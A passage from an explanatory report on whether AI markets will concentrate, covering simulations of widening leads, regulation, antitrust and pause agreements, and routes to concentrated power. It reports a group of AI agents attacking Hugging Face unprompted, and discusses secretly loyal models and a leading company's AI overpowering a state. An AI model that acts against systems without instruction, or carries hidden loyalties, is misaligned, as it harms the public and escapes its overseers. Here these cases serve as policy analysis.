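The tests also require *f* + *g* to be positive when chips are plentiful, and *f* + *j* to exceed *m* when chips are scarce and capital adjusts quickly.

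Suppose chips are plentiful and *f* and *g* are both 0.25. Imitation alone would then halve each gap in under three years. If *b* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.1, *f* × *g* is 0.0625 and *b* × *r* is only 0.005, so the gaps close. Now suppose *f* and *g* are both 0.2, and *b* and *r* are both 0.9. Then *f* × *g* is only 0.04 and *b* × *r* is 0.81. The logarithmic gaps eventually double about once a year because use and improvement reinforce each other faster than technology leaks to the follower.

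A chip shortage interrupts that loop, but the follower may still not catch up. With *f* and *j* at 0.2, *b* at 0.9 and *m* at 0.1, the left side of the second test is 0.02 and the right side is 0.09, so the follower does not catch up. The leader spends its higher income on chips, uses them to run more AI, learns from that and earns more. This can happen without recursive self-improvement. If *m* were only 0.01, the left side would be 0.038 and the right side 0.009, and the follower would catch up.

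### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow capital, and each lasted 20 simulated years. Sytsma identified the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
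| The gap tends to close | 844 | 21% |
| The gap tends to widen, but stays below 100-fold | 1,132 | 28% |
| 100-fold gap, with self-reinforcing technology | 1,942 | 49% |
| 100-fold gap through reinvestment in hardware | 80 | 2% |
| 100-fold gap through use and learning alone | 2 | 0.05% |

Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and reinvestment drove nearly all the rest. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap closed, but it made the widening more extreme. With fast capital, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one.

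These shares depend on the range of growth rates Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities for the real world. He drew the rate at which technology gaps grow by themselves evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so five-eighths of the runs should have had an intelligence explosion built in. A narrower range would have produced far fewer extreme outcomes. Comparing the runs with and without self-reinforcing technology is more informative. About 78% of the runs with it reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of those without it. In the second row of the table, the average leader was only 30% richer than the follower after 20 years, which few people would call dominance.

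Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and slows both its learning and its reinvestment. A strong version prevented a 100-fold gap in 12% of cases where technology reinforced itself and 93% of cases where it did not. A milder policy, discouraging other countries from adopting the leader's AI, prevented the gap in at most 1% and 19% of those cases, respectively.

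Acting before the gap reached fivefold raised the success rate of strong denial against self-reinforcing technology to about 25%. Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action. This conclusion fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology better than the runs without it. In the runs without it, strong denial worked well even when it came later, and weak denial at the fivefold mark succeeded in only 30% of cases.

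### From economies to companies

Developers have similar feedback loops. A company with a better model wins more customers, learns from their work and spends the revenue on chips. It can also reinvest a much larger share of its income than a country can. Sytsma's upper limit for *m* represents spending 10% of national income on AI hardware, while Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

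But unlike a poor country, which has to live largely on its own income, a developer that is behind can get money from elsewhere. Google can fund its models from search advertising, and investors can fund a newcomer that has no revenue. Reinvestment can therefore give one company lasting dominance only if investors and parent companies stop funding its rivals. They might do so if the leader's advantage seemed certain to grow.

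Technology also spreads faster between companies than between rival economies. Even at Sytsma's fastest rate of catch-up, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve. If imitation between developers halved it every four months, *f* would be about 2.1. If a lead in customers halved every year, *g* would be about 0.7. Their product would be about 1.4. Sytsma caps *b* and *r* at 1, so the product of *b* and *r* would always be smaller than that, and the gap would always close while chips were plentiful. An intelligence explosion at one company could still overturn this result by making *f* negative.

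An economy also keeps most of what its AI produces, whereas a developer competing for customers passes much of the benefit on to them through lower prices, and those customers may include its rivals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also so close together that a leader would have to pull away from two well-funded rivals at once, while each was automating its own research.

### Do rivals speed up together?

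The developers' data suggest that rivals speed up by similar amounts, though not always at the same time. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's pretraining curve in response to OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) shows that loss has been falling at both companies. Their loss figures are hard to compare directly, because their models divide text into tokens differently and the companies test them on different data.

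The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and took the lead. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, but then it also roughly doubled in speed, and Anthropic caught up. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have had the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale training in reasoning, and not AI agents doing research.

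That is hard to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI causes most of the current acceleration, though METR also thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, the first company to accelerate led for about a year and then lost its lead. A lead gained through automated research could be just as temporary, especially since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have capable coding agents.

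Unequal access to chips could prevent a follower from retracing the leader's path at the same speed, even with equally good AI. Under the formula for the rate of discovery, a developer with four times a rival's chips for experiments but the same number of researchers makes discoveries twice as fast. If AI systems do the research, chips supply the labour too, so the developer also has four times the labour and makes discoveries four times as fast. A lead in compute is therefore likely to matter more as research becomes automated.

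Agreements to slow down would make a lead harder to keep. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss for this, but agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A leader that waited at each limit would give followers time to catch up, so it would be reluctant to wait unless it trusted them to stop there too.

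### Keeping the best model in-house

A leader that kept its best model for its own research would slow imitation and stop rivals from using the model to speed up their research.

A developer that moves computing from customers to research could lose a lot of sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion directly on serving customers, or nearly $7 in sales for each dollar spent. At that rate, moving $1 billion of computing to research might mean giving up almost $7 billion that could have paid for more chips later. The research might still be worth more when chips are so scarce that money can't buy them quickly.

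Selling an older model while keeping the newest one private would cost less. If Anthropic lost 30% of its sales by doing this for three months, it would lose about $5.0 billion at the third quarter's rate, slightly more than its average quarterly research spending in the first half of the year. It could cover that loss from its cash for a while. But its compute commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027, and it would struggle to meet them if customers left for a better model.

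Whether secrecy is worth the lost sales depends on how fast research is moving. Research is now estimated to move at twice its old speed, so keeping rivals three months behind preserves a lead equal to six months of progress at the old speed. If research moved at ten times the old speed, the same three months would preserve a lead of thirty months, and a leader might accept much larger losses to keep it. Secrecy offers much less protection against a rival whose own AI is just as good at research. If OpenAI could make the same discoveries without seeing Anthropic's best model, Anthropic would lose sales by withholding it and OpenAI would catch up anyway.

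## Do governments entrench the leaders or hold them back?

Even if rivals cannot catch the leading developer, governments can hold it back by delaying its models, cutting off its customers or funding a competitor. They can also protect it, often without meaning to, by making entry more expensive or shutting out foreign rivals.

### Safety rules and the cost of entry

A rule that costs every developer the same amount burdens the smallest developers most. If safety reports and audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its annualized third-quarter revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would spend 20%.

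State legislators have tried to avoid this by sparing small companies. The state laws in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the federal proposal comes from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Measure | Status | Who has the main duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days |
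| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Also pay for independent audits every year from 2028 |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Proposed | Developers of advanced models | Get approval before release |

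Amodei slightly overstates the case when he cites California's threshold as proof that the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies completely. A company below the threshold must still publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about three times Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But these duties cost very little compared with the training run.

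Approval before release could cost a newcomer much more, because it takes time. In the earlier example, a newcomer that needed nine months to match the leader's model had three months left to sell its own, and had to charge $6 a unit to break even. If approval took one month, the newcomer would have two months to sell and have to charge $8. Making the leader wait a month as well wouldn't help, because the newcomer can't start copying a model until the leader releases it.

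Anthropic has asked for binding rules. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory technical testing for frontier models, similar to the testing of aircraft (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Critics such as David Sacks call this regulatory capture, where a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. As Kahn describes the charge, Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, has made a similar criticism of Anthropic's and OpenAI's campaigning: "We don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" (Open Magazine, *AI Safety or Market Control?*). Lonsdale would presumably profit if the rules protected Anthropic, which makes his criticism more credible than a competitor's.

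Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier developers and help their challengers. It favours testing frontier models more strictly than weaker ones, and limiting the pace of the best models while leaving everyone else free to catch up. The example supports him if the rules work that way. If they stretched the time between the leader's models from 12 months to 15, the newcomer would have six months of sales and could break even at $4.

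Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. But a city with that many restaurants can lose a few hundred without much harm to competition, while frontier AI has only about three leading developers. Sacks's most practical objection is that models would have to queue for testing. A long queue at a small agency could harm newcomers more than a strict test that takes a week. It would also matter who wrote the tests. Amodei supports a proposal from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The leading developers could have a lot of influence over such a body.

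### Measures against Chinese models

Chinese companies release the strongest open-weight models, so measures against them could remove one of the main limits on what a leader can charge. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the chairs' examples.

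The security arguments differ in the two cases. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that distilled copies may lack the original model's safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that distillation helps China get around American export controls. The House report focuses more on dependence. It calls the use of Chinese models a security risk and warns that companies would need years to remove them. It recommends keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

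A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would do little about missing safeguards, since attackers elsewhere could still download the weights. It would better address the worry about dependence, particularly for power grids and military contractors.

A general ban would go much further than the House report and would noticeably weaken competition. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier and the best American one about six. On the earlier assumption that a new model earns $1 billion a month until an open-weight model matches it and $100 million a month afterwards, it would earn $3.9 billion in its first year with a three-month lead and $6.6 billion with a six-month lead. The real difference would probably be smaller, because other closed developers compete for the same customers. Cursor's maker would also lose a cheap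 alternative to buying models from Anthropic, its competitor.

Sources disagree about how much a crackdown on distillation would slow Chinese developers. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. If the official is right, stopping distillation would give the leading American developers more time to profit from each model, and therefore more reason to invest in the next one, and would also make them harder to challenge.

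### An agreement to slow down

Frontier developers have also asked for permission to cooperate with one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. A developer that slowed down alone would mostly just lose its place to a rival.

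Such an agreement may be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts automatically condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons. Even a court that weighed the reasons might reject safety as one of them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because it endangered the public.

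| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which can trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The developers agree to pause together | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
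| A law requires them to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence an antitrust plaintiff would need. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim in their complaint that the safety concerns are fake. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says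 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the alleged harm fell on paying subscribers.

Developers could profit from agreeing to slow down even if safety were not a concern. In the earlier model of competition on quality, two firms each made $25 billion before research, spent half on research and kept $12.5 billion. If they agreed to halve that spending, each would keep $18.75 billion without raising prices, but their customers would get slower progress.

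That is a good reason to be suspicious of the request, and many people are. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

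But the same model gives a reason to doubt that the agreement would entrench its members. If keeping up cost only $6.25 billion in research, the market would have room for four firms instead of two. The original two would need some way to keep newcomers out, such as control over the safety tests that every firm has to pass. An exemption that covered only the pace of research, not prices, customers or safety tests, would be much less useful to a cartel.

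Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a limited antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but according to the consumers' complaint, Congress had enacted none by September. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many preferred official guidance. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a planned collaboration. The letter would give some reassurance, but it would not bind state attorneys general, a limit that Felstead notes applies to federal enforcers' restraint generally.

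Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would be the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one for now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that includes speed limits. Such limits would hold the leader back, since followers could catch up while it waited.

### Anthropic's conflicts with Washington

Governments can also act against a single developer. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the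 Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended Trump's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Neither decision was a final judgment, but together they left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts that spring and free to work for other agencies.

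Losing the Pentagon as a customer did not hold Anthropic back much. The contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue in May. But Hegseth had also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors, so a strict version of that ban could have cut off most of Anthropic's compute.

The Commerce Department's temporary export controls in June had a more immediate effect. They led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and worried foreign customers. Kahn reports that the British government began assessing what Britain would lose without access to American models. Britain also has a £500 million fund for its own AI industry, enough to cover about two weeks of Anthropic's research spending at its early 2026 rate.

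Both episodes show that the American government can badly damage a leading developer at short notice. That power may not protect competition, because officials who can punish one developer can also favour another. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, the Pentagon could not have turned to OpenAI, and its threat would have been much weaker.

### Current investigations

Most of the antitrust investigations in AI concern chips and distribution. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes several of them:

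- The FTC is reportedly examining whether Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies, is abusing its control over them while it competes in data-centre chips.
- The Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.
- European regulators are studying Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' chips.

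The Hugging Face deal matters most for frontier developers, because open-weight models put pressure on their prices. If Nvidia made the site work best with its own chips, companies that used open-weight models to avoid relying on one developer would rely more on Nvidia. Nvidia says the site will keep supporting its competitors.

Hugging Face's annual revenue is $150 million, too little for the deal to qualify for an automatic European review. Nvidia's 2024 purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai did not qualify either. The European Commission decided to review it anyway, Nvidia challenged that decision, and a court is due to rule in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, large companies will find it easier to buy small but important AI businesses in Europe.

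### Three policies for a concentrated market

If one developer became dominant, governments could regulate it like an electricity company. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) favour such rules, along with public alternatives and public funding for competitors. They also warn against "the folly of waiting", since an established monopolist would have the money and influence to resist regulation.

Price regulation works best when costs change slowly. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall 13-fold each year. At that rate, a price cap that was right in January would be about 13 times too high a year later. A regulator would also have to decide which failed experiments customers should pay for. Goldstein and Salib add that the proposals conflict, because utility regulation leaves a single supplier in place while public funding for rivals is meant to create more. They also cite economists who warn that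 regulation often outlives the natural monopoly that justified it.

Governments can also keep the market open through interoperability rules and merger control. Interoperability rules require a company to make its product work with its competitors'. In the earlier example, an AI assistant's memory was worth $6 a month to a customer, so a rival had to charge $6 less. If the customer could take $5 worth of that memory to the rival, a $1 discount would be enough. Such a rule would reduce lock-in, but it would not help a rival whose model was years behind.

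Merger control stops a leader from buying its rivals. In the earlier example of a market with room for one newcomer, the newcomer expected to make $3 billion, while keeping it out was worth $11.25 billion to the leader. Both would gain from a takeover at any price between those figures, but customers would be worse off. Skrmetti and Frazier argue that American regulators are repeating the mistake they made when they let large social networks buy their young rivals.

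Stricter competition rules could backfire by cutting off funding for the leaders' rivals. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests that governments might bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. That would reduce Nvidia's influence, but Nvidia was reportedly going to provide half of Thinking Machines' next funding round, and few other investors may be willing to put up that money instead.

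Goldstein and Salib would regulate AI's other dangers but leave market power alone for now. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which they read as showing that innovation is highest when companies face some competition but can still profit from their inventions. They think today's market may be close to that point, because leaders earn high profits for a few months before followers take them away. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured what level of competition is best for AI. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a state-funded developer could compete for researchers and chips unless the government matched the leaders' spending.

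Waiting makes sense only while a mistake can still be corrected. Suppose acting now would cost $50 billion a year in lost innovation but prevent a permanent monopoly that would cost $2 trillion. Waiting another year would then be better only if the chance of the monopoly becoming permanent that year was below 2.5%. When leads last a few months, the chance may well be that low. If automated research started to widen one developer's lead, the chance could rise above 2.5% before a government had time to pass a law.

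Merger control depends less on correctly estimating the chance of lasting dominance. It preserves rivals if one developer would otherwise dominate, and does little harm if the market stays competitive. Price regulation is easier to postpone, because a government can cap a monopolist's prices later but cannot easily recreate competitors that the monopolist has bought. In the meantime, the government would still have to gather evidence on costs and prices and remain strong enough to impose a cap.

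## What does market structure imply for fears of concentrated power?

Many fears about AI concern whether anyone could overrule a dominant developer, more than what it would charge. A government can cap a monopolist's prices only while the monopolist has to obey it. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei is uneasy about how power has concentrated in the AI industry "overnight" and by accident.

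### Four routes to concentrated power

*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways AI could leave a small group making all of society's important decisions. The main ones require very different conditions in the AI market.

| Route | What it needs from the market | Would rival developers prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company with far stronger AI overpowers the state | A large gap in capability, perhaps only briefly | Only if they are close behind at the time |
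| A rich company captures politics | Large profits for many years | Partly, by competing the profits away |
| Officials or company insiders use AI to seize power | Control of AI systems that the state depends on, which is possible with one developer or several | Not by themselves |
| A few developers act together or merge with the state | No single leader | No, because the rivals take part |

A company could overpower a state by hacking the state's weapons, secretly building its own, or planning and persuading far better than any official. Cotra argues that once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow large enough to make this possible. Governments might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect themselves from it. The company wouldn't need any customers, and its advantage would have to last only until it had overpowered the state.

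Capturing politics takes longer. Suppose a company with 0.1% of the world's income doubles its income every year while everyone else's grows by 3%. It would need more than ten years to earn as much as the rest of the world combined. If rivals caught up after two years and its growth fell to 3%, its share would stay at about 0.4% of the world's income.

A company can influence one government with much less money than that. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm with market power has both the money and a good reason to seek political influence. The firm can then use that influence to protect its market. Competition weakens this cycle by reducing profits but may not end it. In the future that Goldstein and Salib imagine, each of four competing companies still makes $100 billion a year, several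 times what all sides spent on the 2024 American federal elections.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry about people seizing power from inside a government or a company. Coup plotters have normally needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. Military AI systems might obey a head of government even when the orders were illegal. A company insider might also secretly train a model to be loyal to them, then sell it to the army.

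Buying from several developers helps only if a plotter needs to control more than one developer's model. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 5% chance of selling the army a model with a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one model is compromised is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. One compromised model might be enough, since Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. If every use of force needed approval from two suppliers' models, the plotter would need two compromised models, which has about a 0.7% chance. But extra suppliers don't help if all their models obey the same official.

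Developers could also share power. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, several companies automate their research within months of one another, and the US government merges American AI development into one project. The leading company gets only three of the nine seats on the project's council. But it also supplies the council's AI advisers and uses them to steer decisions its way.

Power could shift even if nobody set out to seize it. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration*, argues that automation moves income from workers to owners of capital however many developers compete. Competition would affect only which owners gained. Workers now receive about 55% of national income. If that share collapsed, strikes would lose their force, and governments would rely on taxing AI much as oil states rely on oil.

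### Competitive markets and accountable power

China shows that competition between companies doesn't make political power contestable. Its AI developers compete fiercely, but Segal, in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The AI Balance of Power*, sees little question that the Communist Party is in command.

A company can also dominate its market and still be subject to the government. AT&T supplied most American telephone service for decades and had money and lobbyists, but it had no way to resist the court order that broke it up in 1984. The sociologist Michael Mann divides power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds, and the LessWrong post observes that these are often surprisingly independent. They may be less independent for an AI developer, because the same model could run businesses, write propaganda and find flaws in military software.

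*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which examines human rights in the European Union, applies a practical test of contestability that requires more than the existence of another product on the market. People affected by a decision should be able to understand it, change providers or get someone to review it.

A competitive market might even give more companies a chance to seize power. Recent leads have lasted 54 days on average. If each new leader had a 1% chance of using its lead to take control of a government before a rival overtook it, the chance that at least one would succeed within five years would be about 29%. Today's leads are probably much too small for even a 1% chance, but automated research could widen them without making them last longer. An antitrust authority that looked only at market shares and how often the leader changed would still consider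 the market healthy.

### The race to escape velocity

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* describes a company as reaching escape velocity when it outruns the coalition that forms against it. Whether it succeeds depends on its power and how fast it grows, and on its opponents' combined power and readiness to unite, which the paper calls "coalescability".

A simple formula captures the idea. If a company has power *P*, which doubles every *d* months, and its opponents have combined power *C*, they have

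*d* × log₂(*C*/*P*) months

before it overtakes them. Opponents who start 100 times as strong have about 6.6 doublings. During the burst of growth that the essay cites, Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled about every two months, which would give them 14 months. At the third quarter's growth rate of 45%, they would have about three years. Revenue is only a rough substitute for power, and opponents who were growing too would have longer.

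According to the essay, AI will remove some of the usual limits on a company's growth. If AI agents can do most kinds of work, start-ups can no longer beat large companies by being cleverer or leaner, and the difficulty of coordinating staff stops slowing large companies down. One commenter adds that copies of the same model may cooperate better with each other than with a rival company's models, which would make size a bigger advantage.

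The historical examples are weaker support. Napoleon's enemies formed one coalition after another without needing a pause in his expansion. He defeated three of these coalitions between 1805 and 1809, and another forced him to abdicate in 1814, after he had lost most of his army in Russia.

Nazi Germany's strongest opponents joined the war against it after attacks by Germany and Japan, not simply because they recognised the danger. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and sent it raw materials until Germany invaded in June 1941. The United States entered the war after Japan attacked it, and Germany then declared war on it. A company that grows by selling useful products gives its opponents no such shock, and many of them will be its customers.

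The three defeats that the essay attributes to coalitions also all come from the modern period, when would-be hegemons have usually lost. Layne describes a "seemingly ironclad rule" that, since about 1500, other great powers combine against hegemons and defeat them. The rule looks much weaker over a longer period. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) studied eight international systems across more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. Rome came to dominate the Mediterranean, and Qin had conquered its Chinese rivals by 221 BC. Both had grown over generations, so coalitions do not always stop a power that rises slowly.

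Size may therefore matter as much as speed. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make a related argument about the United States, that once one state is powerful enough, the usual constraints from other states largely stop working (reviewed in Stuenkel, 2015).

An AI developer, unlike Napoleon's France, has a government above it, so the East India Company may be a better comparison. The company conquered much of India with its own army, and its Indian rivals failed to stop it. The British Parliament gradually took control of the company from 1773 and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858. The US government can likewise restrict a developer's exports or cancel its contracts without a coalition, as it showed with Anthropic in 2026.

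That check works only while the government can manage without the developer. Segal notes that American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran even as the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government also does little AI research itself. It spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

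A government strong enough to control the leading developer could itself become the hegemon. In a reply to a comment, the essay's author suggests that if OpenAI stays level with Anthropic, the most likely hegemon is a combination of parts of the US government and a few groups inside the developers.

### Racing against concentration

Several equally strong developers can check one another, but competition may also push them to cut safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a model for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. A company with a large lead would have time for those tests, but fewer outsiders would be able to find its mistakes. Konwinski considers that outside scrutiny essential to safety.

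Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the racing side of this trade-off. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Delay gives safety research more time. A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total danger by at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

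Here *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly cost of waiting. *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner of the commercial race, and *κ* measures how much finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning. The threshold rises with *N* partly because each developer counts only its own share of the losses a catastrophe would cause the industry.

With three developers, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that maximised the developers' joint value, a reduction of only 0.25% would justify a month's delay.

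| Developers | Compute spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

With only one developer, the formula also gives a risk of 0.25%, so a monopolist would go as slowly as developers under the common rule. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so these figures aren't forecasts. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. Gan also counts only the developers' own losses from a catastrophe, so even a monopolist might accept more risk than the public would.

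A monopoly might be safer once it existed, but Hadshar warns that competing to become one could make developers more reckless. Gan's model supports this. With three developers, if the winner's prize were three-quarters of the industry's value instead of half, they would spend 95% of their compute on capability research and the risk would rise to 81%. If the prize were a quarter, the risk would be 49%. Developers who believe that one company will dominate can therefore create danger even if they are wrong.

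Companies that fall behind may take the most risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were losing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. That is only modest evidence about companies, whose decisions involve boards, regulators and much larger stakes.

A leader gains much less from slowing down alone when its rivals are close. If only one of the three developers in Gan's model adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 does not solve this problem, because it calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

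Two rivals might restrain each other without a law. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. There is no risk while safety research keeps up with the best model. If the companies start level with each other and with safety research, both do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)

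Here *λ* is the effective yearly risk from racing, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible AI progress, and *α* − *β* is the yearly growth in each company's profits when both race. If those profits grow 20% a year and safety progresses at half the maximum speed of AI, the risk must be at least 10% a year.

Even then, both companies may keep racing because neither gains by slowing down alone. Restraint is also harder if they can hide their newest models, since a company that breaks the truce can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

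In Gan's model, a common rule gives as much time as a monopoly would, and it leaves several developers in place to check one another. If nobody can enforce such a rule, the choice between racing and a monopoly depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% with racing and 4% with a monopoly. The monopoly is then safer only if it adds less than 21 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad seizure of power. If racing carries a 5% risk, a monopoly can reduce that risk by at most five percentage points, so the argument for accepting one is much weaker.

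### Cotra's two proposals

Cotra doubts that governments could keep several developers exactly level and worries that a tight race would leave less time for safety. She is interested in two other rules that would limit what a leader could do with its advantage.

One proposal would require AI companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. A bank or government department could then defend itself with the same model the developer has. Rivals could use it in their own research, and everyone would have a better idea of how far AI had progressed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that openness makes mutual restraint easier.

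However, some models may be too dangerous to sell to everyone, for example because they could help someone make a biological weapon. For such models, Hadshar suggests giving access to trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors. That would help the government defend itself but leave out most companies and citizens.

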